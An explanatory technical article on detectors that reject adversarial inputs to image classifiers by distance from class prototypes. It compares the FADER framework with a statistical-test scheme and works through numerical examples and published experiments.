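# A common framework for adversarial example detectors that reject inputs far from class prototypes

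## Background: adversarial examples, classifiers that may refuse, and class prototypes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the usual illustration, a photograph looks the same to a person after the change, but an image classifier assigns it to an unrelated class. Some defences let the classifier refuse to label an input. They compare the input with prototypes, which are reference points for the classes the network has learned, and reject it if it is too far from all of them. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) showed that many of these detectors share one structure, which draws on older research into classifiers that abstain and recognition systems that encounter objects of unknown kinds.

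### Networks and perturbation budgets

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into a vector of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous layer's vector into a new one. The network computes h_m(…h_2(h_1(x))…), where h_j is the function that layer j has learned. The output of layer j, written z_j, is the representation of x at that layer. The last layer produces one score per class. A final step called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. People usually read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence.

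Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks while trying to see which features of an image a network relied on. They searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, expecting a new background or a differently shaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

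Any study of these attacks has to limit how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it must be stated together with the norm that measures the change. Suppose a four-pixel image has values (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6) and an altered copy has values (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8). The differences are 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.2. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of this change, which is the square root of 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.3. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel, 0.2. With ε = 0.25, the attack is within the budget under the L∞ norm but exceeds it under the L2 norm. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the gap between the two norms widens as the number of pixels grows. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a shift of 0.1 in every pixel has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of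 2.8.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that makes the score of some wrong class exceed the score of the true class by as much as possible. For a neural network, the attacker can follow the gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that increases this difference fastest. Biggio and Roli criticise the common practice of looking for the smallest change that changes the predicted class. An attacker with budget to spare has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two classes, so catching only examples that do is weak evidence that a detector works.

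### Answering correctly or declining to answer

Defences fall into two families, which Crecchi and colleagues call complementary. In robust learning, the designer trains the network to classify attacked inputs correctly, typically by adding adversarial examples to the data during training. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, because every training step includes an attack. In detection, the designer adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs, often to a network that someone else has already trained. According to Biggio and Roli, robust training tends to put a margin between the classes, while rejection encloses the region around each class and refuses inputs that fall outside.

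The theory of classifiers that may refuse to answer predates concern with attackers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines a model with a reject option as a function that returns either a prediction or a special rejection symbol. The classical rule for choosing between them, known as Chow's rule, minimizes expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of λ and a right answer has no loss. If the most probable class has probability p given the input, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, and refusing has a lower expected loss whenever p < 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the model should refuse whenever its best class has a probability below 0.9. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957.

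Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are right. It rejects ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish this from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. They list adversarial examples as one source of novelty, alongside broken sensors and data that drift over time. They also note that a model that learns only the probability of each class given the input supports only ambiguity rejection, because it has no information about how unusual the input is. Standard neural networks are models of this kind.

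### Why softmax confidence is a poor alarm

Softmax outputs must add up to one and depend only on the differences between class scores, so they cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of the classes. A network can therefore assign high confidence to a class for an unfamiliar input simply because the other classes' scores are even lower.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, the most common type, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions, and on each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by ever larger positive numbers moves it away from the origin along a straight line. Because the regions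 are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there each class score changes at a constant rate, and for almost every direction one class has the highest rate. That class's lead over the others grows without limit, so its softmax output approaches 1.

In the same paper, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not apply to them directly. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of it on each of four datasets.

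*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) disputes the usual lesson from such results. It argues that magnified inputs are an unusual kind of novel input, and that two-dimensional plots of growing confidence are misleading about deep networks on complex tasks, because those networks filter the input for features relevant to the task. Results from Hein and colleagues give this some support, since their MNIST network had a mean confidence of only 0.46 on unscaled noise. The objection is weaker when an attacker chooses the input. When Hein and colleagues used an optimiser to alter the noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel, mean confidence rose to 1.000 on all four datasets, which made a confidence threshold useless.

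### Open space, abating scores and prototypes

Computer vision researchers had already encountered the problem without attackers. In open-set recognition, some test inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, and the system should label them as unknown. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a plane. It labels everything on the dog side of the plane as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training set, so it can mistake a raccoon for a dog.

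They measured the fault with a quantity called open space risk. Open space is the part of feature space far from all known examples of the class. The risk is the volume of open space that the classifier assigns to the class, divided by the total volume it assigns to the class. For example, suppose the training examples of a class sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and "near" means within a distance of 1. The space from 0 to 4 is then near, and the rest is open. Between −10 and 10, a linear classifier that accepts everything above 0 accepts ten units of length, of which six are open, so its risk is 0.6. Between −100 and 100, its risk is 0.96. A classifier that accepts only the interval from 0 to 4 has a risk of zero.

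*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced compact abating probability, a type of score that keeps the risk down and on which later detectors rely. With such a score, the probability of belonging to a class falls as the input moves away from that class's training data and towards open space. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) gives the strict form of the condition, in which the function decreases monotonically with distance from a positive training sample. A simple instance is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to a known example. It equals 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.02 at distance 2. The score never reaches zero, so a detector using it needs a threshold. If the detector accepts only scores above 0.5, it accepts only points within a distance of about 0.83, and the accepted region is bounded.

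The known example in that formula is a prototype, a stored or learned reference point that represents a class. It may be a single training example, the mean of the class's training examples, or a support vector, which is a training example that a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) keeps because it helps determine the boundary between classes.

A classifier that compares inputs with prototypes can still be confident about an input far from all of them if it normalizes the distances across classes. Bendale and Boult (2014) make this point in *Towards Open World Recognition* about classifiers that choose the nearest class mean and then apply softmax to the distances. In the version they discuss, each class's probability is exp(−d/2) divided by the sum of these terms over all classes, where d is the input's distance from the class mean. An input at distances 1 and 11 from two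 class means gets a probability of 0.993 for the nearer class, and so does an input at distances 1001 and 1011. Without the division, the nearer class's score would be 0.61 for the first input and practically zero for the second.

Bendale and Boult also proved that a sum of abating scores with non-negative weights always has a threshold at which open space risk is zero. They warn that at this threshold the system may accept almost nothing beyond its training data. The theorem is also limited when the scores come from a deep network. It concerns volume in the space where one measures distance, and their extension to other spaces covers only linear transformations. A deep network is not linear, so a small accepted region of z_j can correspond to a very large set of images. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) surveyed the open-set algorithms that provably bound the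 risk from unknown classes, and still judged current techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially with deep networks.

Adversarial examples are close to genuine images in pixel space by construction, so their pixel distance from the training data reveals little. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, therefore measured distance in a late layer of the network, using the mean representation of each class as its prototype. In one of their examples, faint changes to a photograph of a hammerhead shark made the network classify it as a scuba diver. Their method rejected the image because its representation was far from that of a typical scuba diver. They expected the method to fail on a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar representations. They did not test the method systematically on adversarial images,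 arguing that the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes were chosen.

### The manifold hypothesis

Detectors of this type assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data occupy a thin region, the data manifold, inside a space with far more dimensions. For example, hardly any of the possible settings of 784 pixels look like a digit, and most look like static. As Crecchi and colleagues explain, the defences also assume that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and so use an input's distance from it to detect them.

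The second assumption does not follow from the first, and some evidence counts against it. Biggio and Roli distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. A blind-spot example has a representation far from all training data, in a region that the training procedure could assign to any class with almost no increase in training loss, so rejection by distance can catch it. An indistinguishable example has a representation that lies among the training data of the wrong class, so no rule based only on that representation can tell it from a genuine member of that class. In their experiments with a robot's vision system, rejection helped at small perturbations but stopped helping at larger ones, even though the altered pictures still looked nothing like the attacker's target class. They attribute this failure to the representation, which only changes to the network's deeper layers can fix.

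### Measuring a detector under attack

Whether an attack produces blind-spot or indistinguishable examples depends a good deal on what the attacker is trying to do. In a static attack, the attacker ignores the detector, pushes the input towards a wrong class of the undefended network, and submits the result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and its rejection rule and works against both. This distinction is separate from access to the network, since an attacker who knows every weight of the classifier still mounts a static attack if they ignore the detector.

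Crecchi and colleagues show that adapting the attack can take only a small change. Their adaptive attacker lowers the defended system's score for the true class and raises the highest score among the wrong classes, excluding the reject class. This steers the search toward inputs that score highly for a real class. A static attack lacks this guidance and may well land in a rejection region by chance, which makes the defence look better than it is.

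The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. Crecchi and colleagues set their threshold so that this rate was 10%. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that the system either rejects or classifies correctly. If an attacker submits 1,000 altered images, and the system rejects 300, classifies 450 correctly and misclassifies 250, accuracy under attack is 75%.

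Neither number means much without the other, since a detector that refuses everything scores 100% on both. Shrinking the region accepted for each class catches more attacks but also refuses more clean inputs. The scoring rule counts a refused clean image as a mistake, but counts the same image as a success if it is altered imperceptibly and refused again. A plot of accuracy against ε can therefore jump by as much as the false rejection rate as soon as ε exceeds zero, before the attack has had any notable effect.

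## The framework: from features to a decision to reject

Crecchi and colleagues start from a trained network and leave its weights unchanged. The detector's designer chooses some of the network's layers and attaches a small classifier to each. When an input arrives, the network computes its representations, the attached classifiers score them, and a final rule uses the scores to pick a class or reject the input. Each step has its own symbol, so a reader can compare two detectors step by step and see where they differ.

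### Layer detectors, the score matrix and the combiner

Let c be the number of classes. The layer detector φ_j maps the representation z_j to a vector s_j of c support scores, one for each class. With detectors on k layers, these vectors form the rows of a k × c score matrix S. The multilayer detectors in the FADER experiments used three layers on data with ten classes, so S held 30 scores for each image. The combiner σ maps S to the detector's output o. When a detector uses only one layer, σ is the identity function.

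In the 2020 preprint, Crecchi and colleagues treat a score as the probability that the input is a natural member of the class, judged from that layer. In the 2022 journal version, it is the probability that the input belongs to the class. The preprint's definition suits a rejecting detector better because it lets all c scores fall to zero together, whereas probabilities of belonging to one of c classes normally sum to 1, as softmax outputs do. According to the preprint, every layer detector should score class t near 1 and the other classes near 0 for a clean input of class t. If the scores are low or unreliable, σ should give every class a low output.

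In the journal version, σ can return a single anomaly score for the input instead of one score per class. Some detectors need this option because they never compare classes.

The framework has no separate symbol for prototypes. φ_j includes them, along with the distance measure and the function that turns a distance into a score. Two detectors can therefore have different φ_j even if they store the same training examples and use the same distance measure. For example, one may sum a bell-shaped function of the distances, while the other counts how many of the closest examples belong to each class.

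### The rejection rule

The last function, ω, takes the network's own output vector y and the detector's output o, and returns c + 1 numbers: one per class and one for rejection. The preprint gives it an explicit form:

ω(y, o, θ) = [o + α·y; θ]

Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, writes the rule for one of these detectors as choosing the highest-scoring class from 0 to c, where class 0 stands for rejection and always scores θ. The semicolon in the formula adds this threshold to the score vector as an extra entry, and α sets the weight of the network's own output. An input receives a label only if some real class scores above θ, which is equivalent to putting a threshold on the highest score among the real classes.

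In the preprint, Crecchi and colleagues remark that α is zero in every defence they analysed, so the detector alone determines the label and the network only supplies features. A positive α can prevent the system from rejecting inputs. Suppose there are two classes, y holds softmax outputs, θ is 0.3 and α is 0.6. The larger softmax output is at least 0.5, so the network alone contributes at least 0.3 to some class. Any positive support from the detector then puts that class above the threshold, and the system never rejects an input. A smaller α does less harm, but it still adds most to the inputs on which the network is most confident, and an attacker can choose those.

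With α set to zero, the defended system can also correctly classify attacked inputs that the undefended network gets wrong. The share of attacked inputs that the system labels correctly is its accuracy under attack minus the rejection rate.

The remark about α fits some detectors better than others. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) first let the network predict a class, then estimate how densely that class's training examples surround the input. The prediction therefore determines which prototypes to use. No value of α can express this, because the formula adds y to the scores and cannot use y to choose among them. The journal version leaves ω as a general function of y and o, which allows such a rule.

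### A worked example with two prototypes

Suppose a single layer produces representations with two coordinates, and there are two classes, A and B, with one prototype each. A's prototype is at (0, 0) and B's is at (4, 0). The support score is exp(−0.5d²), where d is the distance to the prototype, and θ is 0.3. There is one layer, so σ has no effect, and α is zero.

An input with representation (1, 0) lies at distance 1 from A and 3 from B. Its scores are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011. The rule compares 0.607, 0.011 and 0.3, and the input gets the label A. The same steps for three more inputs give this table:

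| Representation | Score for A | Score for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.607 | 0.011 | A |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0.018 | reject |
| (2.1, 0) | 0.110 | 0.164 | reject |
| (3.2, 0) | 0.006 | 0.726 | B |

Solving exp(−0.5r²) = 0.3 gives r = √(−2 ln 0.3) = 1.55. The detector therefore accepts an input exactly when it lies within 1.55 of either prototype. The point (2, 2) is 2.83 from both, so the detector rejects it.

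Suppose an attacker starts with the clean image of class A at (1, 0) and pushes its representation towards B. Without rejection, the label flips at the midpoint, (2, 0), after a move of 1. A static attack might stop just beyond that, at (2.1, 0), where the detector rejects it and so looks effective. To get past the detector, the attacker has to reach the edge of B's disc at (2.45, 0), which takes a move of 1.45. That is 45% longer in representation space, but how much more the attacker must change the pixels depends on the network.

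If the image at (3.2, 0) is really of class A, it is an indistinguishable example. Its support for B is 0.726, while the clean image at (1, 0) has a support for A of 0.607, so any θ high enough to reject the attacked image also rejects the clean one.

The choice of ω can change the outcome even when every earlier step stays the same. Suppose the input at (3.2, 0) is instead a clean image of B that the network mislabels as A. With α = 0, the system ignores the network and outputs B, which is correct. A rule like that of Feinman and colleagues would reject the input because the support for the predicted class, A, is only 0.006. Rejecting is safer if the network's error is a sign of tampering, but it loses a correct answer if the error is an ordinary mistake.

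The combiner can matter just as much. For the attacked image of A at (3.2, 0), suppose we add a detector at an earlier layer, where the image still resembles its true class and scores 0.61 for A and 0.01 for B. The score matrix then has the rows (0.61, 0.01) and (0.006, 0.726). If σ averages each column, the outputs are 0.308 and 0.368, and the system accepts the image as B. If σ takes the lower score in each column, the outputs are 0.006 and 0.01, and the system rejects the image.

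### Eight detectors in the same notation

Crecchi and colleagues described eight published defences in these terms. Five of them compare an input with stored training examples. One is the density detector of Feinman and colleagues. Neural reject, by Melis and colleagues (2017), attaches a support vector machine to the last hidden layer, and deep neural rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues (2020), does so at several layers. Deep k-nearest neighbours, by Papernot and McDaniel (2018), looks up the classes of the closest training examples at each layer. The fifth, a 2019 detector by Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio, estimates density after using t-SNE to reduce the data to very few dimensions.

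The remaining three have no class prototypes. Metzen and colleagues (2017) train an extra network to tell clean inputs from attacked ones. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) and fortified networks (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) rely on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. The FADER paper lists both as denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore the clean version of a corrupted input.

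In the table below, RBF stands for radial basis function, a function of distance such as exp(−0.5d²) in the example. The last column reproduces the marks from the FADER paper.

| Detector | Layer detector φ | Combiner σ | Trained on adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Kernel density estimate | None | No |
| Neural reject | RBF support vector machine | None | No |
| Deep neural rejection | RBF support vector machine | RBF support vector machine | No |
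| Deep k-nearest neighbours | k-nearest neighbours | Statistical test | No |
| Fortified networks | Denoising autoencoder | None | No |
| Detector subnetwork | Neural network | None | Yes |
| t-SNE density | t-SNE, then kernel density estimate | Support vector machine | Yes |
| MagNet | Denoising autoencoder | None | Yes |

MagNet's mark in the last column is wrong. Meng and Chen write that MagNet "requires only normal examples for training", and present this as one of its two novel properties. The mark for fortified networks also looks wrong, in the opposite direction, because Lamb and colleagues generate adversarial examples during training, penalise the network for misclassifying them, and train the autoencoder to recover the clean representation from the attacked one. Most likely, someone swapped the two rows' marks. The same marks appear in the preprint, the journal version and Sotgiu's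 thesis. The column matters because a detector trained on particular attacks may do well against those but badly against others.

The "No" for kernel density is right for the simplest version, which puts a threshold on the density. But Feinman and colleagues got their best results by also measuring how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. They fed both numbers into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up its weighted inputs, and trained it on adversarial examples from four kinds of attack. In the framework's terms, that version has a combiner, so its mark should be "Yes".

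The three detectors without prototypes fit the notation only loosely. An autoencoder yields one reconstruction error per input, whereas φ should return c scores. MagNet treats its target network as a black box and reads no internal layer. That same network also labels the input after it has passed through the autoencoder, so the remark that α is always zero is wrong here as well. Lamb and colleagues train their autoencoders jointly with the classifier, so there is no finished network for a detector to protect. They also use the autoencoders mainly to pull representations back towards the data manifold, and the reconstruction error is an additional warning signal. The table omits class-mean detectors and feature squeezing.

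Crecchi and colleagues used the common notation to identify two faults shared by the five detectors that store training examples. One is that designers fit the layer detectors separately and then combine them, without optimising the whole for rejection. The other is that the detectors require a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, deep neural rejection kept 15,555 prototypes across three layers and another 10,000 in the combiner, which compares each new set of 30 scores with stored ones. It took 16.9 seconds to classify 5,000 images, against 1.2 seconds for the undefended network. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the network ran on a graphics card and the detectors on an ordinary processor. Their remedy, FADER, replaces each support vector machine with a small RBF network.

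### A rival scheme built from statistical tests

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2021) divides the same task differently, into four stages: layer statistics, normalisation, aggregation into a score, and decision. The scheme requires a trained deep neural network (DNN) and a set of clean, labelled inputs that the network did not train on.

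At every layer, the detector computes c + 1 statistics, where c is the number of classes. Each statistic grows as the input's representation becomes less typical, whereas a support score shrinks. One statistic compares the input with clean inputs for which the network predicted the same class. The other c each compare it with clean inputs that truly belong to one of the classes, since the new input's true class is unknown.

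The designer chooses the statistic. Raghuram and colleagues use the classes of the k nearest neighbours. Suppose k is 10 and clean inputs predicted as B have on average nine neighbours from B and one from A. A new input, also predicted as B, has four from B and six from A. The statistic multiplies each observed count by the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count and adds the results, which gives 6 ln(6/1) + 4 ln(4/9) = 7.5. If inputs that truly belong to A have on average nine neighbours from A and one from B, the statistic for A is 6 ln(6/9) + 4 ln(4/1) = 3.1. The higher value for B means that the input is less typical of its predicted class than of A, as one would expect if someone had altered an image of A to be classified as B.

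A statistic of 7.5 might be extreme at one layer and ordinary at another. The normalisation stage therefore replaces each statistic with a p-value, the share of comparable clean inputs whose statistic at that layer is at least as large. For clean inputs, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so they can be compared across layers. The detector can also compute p-values for pairs of layers, or for all layers at once, to catch unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

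Aggregation then merges the p-values from different layers. One option, Fisher's method, adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the p-values. To detect adversarial examples, Raghuram and colleagues divide the largest merged p-value among the classes that the network did not predict by the merged p-value for the predicted class. The score is the logarithm of this ratio. Suppose the altered image has p-values of 0.02 and 0.3 at two layers for B, its predicted class, and 0.5 and 0.05 for A. The products are 0.006 for B and 0.025 for A, so the score is ln(0.025/0.006) = 1.4. A clean image of B, with p-values of 0.5 and 0.6 for B and 0.01 at both layers for A, scores ln(0.0001/0.3) = −8.0. The detector compares the score with a threshold to classify the input as "normal" or "anomaly".

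Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but the layers of a network are not, because each computes its output from the one before. Raghuram and colleagues acknowledged this and also tried the harmonic mean of the p-values, which allows for dependence, but it performed about the same or slightly worse.

The ratio relies on the hypothesis that an attacked input remains typical of its true class but is untypical of the class the network predicts. This is reasonable for small changes, but it fails for the attacked image at (3.2, 0) in the two-prototype example, which is typical of B and untypical of A. A detector of this kind can still catch such an image if the attack is detectable at other layers, which is why it tests many of them.

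In experiments on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the method beat five earlier detectors in almost all comparisons. One of the attacks targeted detectors that count neighbours. The attacker knew the network completely but only part of the detector, and might not have known its threshold or which layers it used. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who also knew the detector completely.

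### Where the two schemes differ

Both schemes include deep k-nearest neighbours. The FADER table describes its combiner only as a "statistical test". Raghuram and colleagues separate that test into a layer statistic, which is the number of neighbours that share the predicted class, and a normalisation, which converts that number to a p-value. The layer statistic is related to their own but simpler.

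The FADER framework has no symbol for normalisation, so its table does not show whether a detector makes its layers comparable before merging them, and detectors often do not. Raghuram and colleagues point out that several well-known detectors, including one by Lee and colleagues (2018) that measures distance to class means, pass raw statistics to a logistic regression (σ in the FADER notation). They show that this amounts to a weighted sum of the statistics with a threshold on the total. The weights then have to compensate for any difference in scale between layers, and the designer has to fit them on examples of known attacks.

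The scheme of Raghuram and colleagues also makes it easier to express conflict between the network and the detector, because it tests the network's prediction against the alternatives. When α is zero, the preprint's rule ignores that prediction, so an input with strong support for class B gets the label B whether the network predicted A or B.

The FADER framework is clearer about what the user receives. Its output includes a class, so it can correct the network's prediction as well as reject the input. Raghuram and colleagues' scheme outputs only a judgment of the network's prediction, so a user who sees "anomaly" learns nothing about the true class. The evaluations differ accordingly. Raghuram and colleagues report how well the scores separate clean inputs from attacked ones over a range of thresholds, while Crecchi and colleagues fix a threshold and count correct answers and refusals together,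 so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

The FADER paper also emphasises distance more, explicitly requiring scores that decrease as an input moves away from the training data. Raghuram and colleagues require only that a larger statistic indicate a larger deviation from clean inputs, and their neighbour counts can miss that an input is far from the training data. If each prototype in the two-prototype example is replaced with a cluster of training examples, all the nearest neighbours of an input at (100, 0) belong to B. Its counts therefore look like those of an ordinary member of B at that layer, even though exp(−0.5d²) is almost zero. The same objection applies to deep k-nearest neighbours, although the FADER table includes it.

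### Swapping one part at a time

If the parts are separate, a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) does this for the representation. It pairs three representations of CIFAR-10 images in AlexNet, an older image network, with six detectors and fits every pair on clean inputs. It then averages AUROC over 16 attacks. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The penultimate layer, just before the class scores, was the best representation for five of the six detectors. With the best detector for each representation, the penultimate layer averaged 0.918 and the "knowledge matrix", which the paper advocates, averaged 0.798.

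A detector from outside this grid beat every representation in it. It measures distances to class means at several layers and combines them using a logistic regression fitted separately to each attack. The detectors in the grid were fitted only on clean inputs, so its advantage could come from the extra layers or from the attack examples.

Swapping the network itself is harder because, as *GraphRectify* (2026) observes, a detector that reads internal representations is coupled to the network that produces them. Prototypes are points in the coordinates of one layer. Another network may have a layer of the same size, but its 512 numbers will measure different things, so distances to the old prototypes will be meaningless. Retraining the protected network can have the same effect. If it does, the designer has to rebuild the layer detectors, refit the combiner and set θ again.

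## Feature extraction: which layer the distance is measured in

Distance to a prototype is informative only if members of a class lie close together in the space where the detector measures it. In pixel space they often do not. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with ink at 1 and background at 0. Moving the line one pixel sideways switches 20 pixels off and 20 on, which gives an L2 distance of √40, or 6.3. Adding a bar of eight pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but gives a distance of only √8, or 2.8, so the 7 is closer to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is.

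The mismatch is worse when the change is chosen deliberately. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. With an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only after about 50 directions. A harmless change of the same length is just as far from the original image, so no threshold on pixel distance can separate the two.

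The meaning of distance between two images depends on the layer where it is measured. The first layers of an image network respond to small local patterns such as edges, and their output still changes considerably when an object moves, so distance there behaves much like pixel distance. Middle layers combine these patterns into textures and parts. The last layers keep mainly the information that helps tell the classes apart, which brings a shifted 1 closer to the original 1 and moves a 7 farther away. This makes prototypes useful, but it also means that the network magnifies some small differences between images, which an attacker can search for.

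### The iCub experiment

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, measured this effect in the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot. A human teacher shows iCub objects, names them and corrects its mistakes. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network after each lesson, so it extracts features with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It crops the image around the object to 128 × 128 colour pixels and reads 4,096 numbers from fc7, the network's penultimate layer. A much smaller classifier, which the robot can update quickly, then assigns the class.

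The data had 28 classes, with four examples of each of seven types of object, such as cups and plates. Melis and colleagues used 100 images per class for training. They compared a linear support vector machine (SVM), an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and neural reject, which adds a rejection threshold of zero to the RBF SVM. When neural reject rejects an image, the iCub robot could ask its teacher for the label.

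The attacker followed the gradient back through both the classifier and the network, under an L2 limit, ε, that the researchers gradually raised. The attack aimed for any wrong class in one version and for a chosen class in the other. The two classifiers without rejection lost accuracy at about the same rate. The rejecting classifier lost accuracy more slowly in most cases, and its accuracy rose when ε was very small. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images immediately land in regions far from the training data, where the system rejects them. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because it counts rejections as correct only when ε is above zero. As ε grew, the images drifted into the region of another class and the rejecting classifier's advantage shrank. A stricter threshold helped considerably, but it also made the system reject more clean images.

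To find out why the defence failed at larger budgets, the researchers changed each training image by an L2 distance of 10, once at random and once in the adversarial direction. They then measured how far the fc7 features moved. The random change moved them by 0.022 on average and the adversarial change by 2.386, about 108 times as far. Each image has 49,152 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 255, a distance of 10 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.045, far less than one step of brightness.

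Any classifier built on fc7 inherits this instability. To remedy this, Melis and colleagues propose constraining the network during training so that small changes in the image cause small changes in the features. A limit on how far features can move is also the starting point for provable guarantees.

### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

The drift that Melis and colleagues observed turns blind-spot examples into indistinguishable ones, and once that happens, changing φ, σ or θ cannot help. Suppose an attacked image of a cup and a genuine image of a plate have the same representation z_j at layer j. The layer detector φ_j then returns the same scores for both. Every later layer computes its output from z_j, so the later representations and the network's output y are also the same. If the detector reads only layer j and the layers after it, both images have the same score matrix S,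 and the combiner σ returns the same output for both. The system therefore accepts both or rejects both, whatever the value of θ.

Two representations are rarely identical, but smooth scores make nearly identical ones almost as hard to tell apart. The score exp(−0.5d²) changes by at most 0.61 per unit of distance, so if two representations are 0.01 apart, their support from any one prototype differs by at most 0.0061.

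Detection is strictly impossible only where attacked and clean representations overlap. An attacked image may be close to a class by ordinary distance and still differ consistently from its members, for instance along a direction in which genuine members hardly vary. A detector that weights directions differently, or one trained on attacked images, might detect the difference. Whether an example counts as indistinguishable therefore depends partly on how φ measures distance.

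An attacker can also deliberately make images whose distances overlap with those of normal inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse of the usual attack, in which the image changes a great deal but the network keeps its original label. A detector measuring distance in the penultimate layer caught every such image until the attack also minimised that distance, after which it caught none. A second detector, fitted on separate data, failed in the same way, so the attacker needed to know only that some detector of this type was in use.

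### Inspecting several layers

If two images have the same features at one layer of a network, they have the same features at every later layer, though they may still differ at earlier ones. This is the basic reason to measure distance at more than one layer. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) give this reason for extending the iCub defence in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. They note that adversarial examples become indistinguishable from the target class at the last layer even for small perturbations.

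Static attacks can already produce this result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the density detector of Feinman and colleagues on the last hidden layer. The detector caught the paper's attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) directly measured where in a network the damage occurs. They compared clean images with altered copies, taking the squared distance between the two representations at each layer and dividing it by the number of features. They then computed the factor by which this quantity grew from each layer to the next, so values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 would give growth factors of 2 and 15. They used harmless changes, such as crops, flips and random noise, to set an upper bound for each step.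 Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacked copies exceeded the bound at one or more steps 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for harmless copies. The largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

An attacked image can thus resemble its true class up to some layer and another class soon after. A detector with prototypes on both sides of the jump could detect this conflict. But this experiment compares each attacked image with its clean original, which a detector in use does not have. Some images produced by two of the stronger attacks also stayed within the bound at every step.

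Earlier layers are larger, so using them takes more computation. The detector compares the input with each prototype across every feature, and an SVM detector's running time grows in proportion to the number of prototypes times the number of features. The FADER paper (Crecchi et al.) reports the following sizes for deep neural rejection on MNIST. The last column is the product of the two before it.

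| Layer | Features | Prototypes | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional | 1,600 | 2,304 | 3,686,400 |
| Third convolutional | 576 | 2,375 | 1,368,000 |
| Fully connected | 32 | 736 | 23,552 |

Using all three layers instead of the last one multiplies the number of prototypes by about 7 but the number of stored values by about 216. With the combiner included, memory for the prototypes grows from 188 kilobytes to 43 megabytes.

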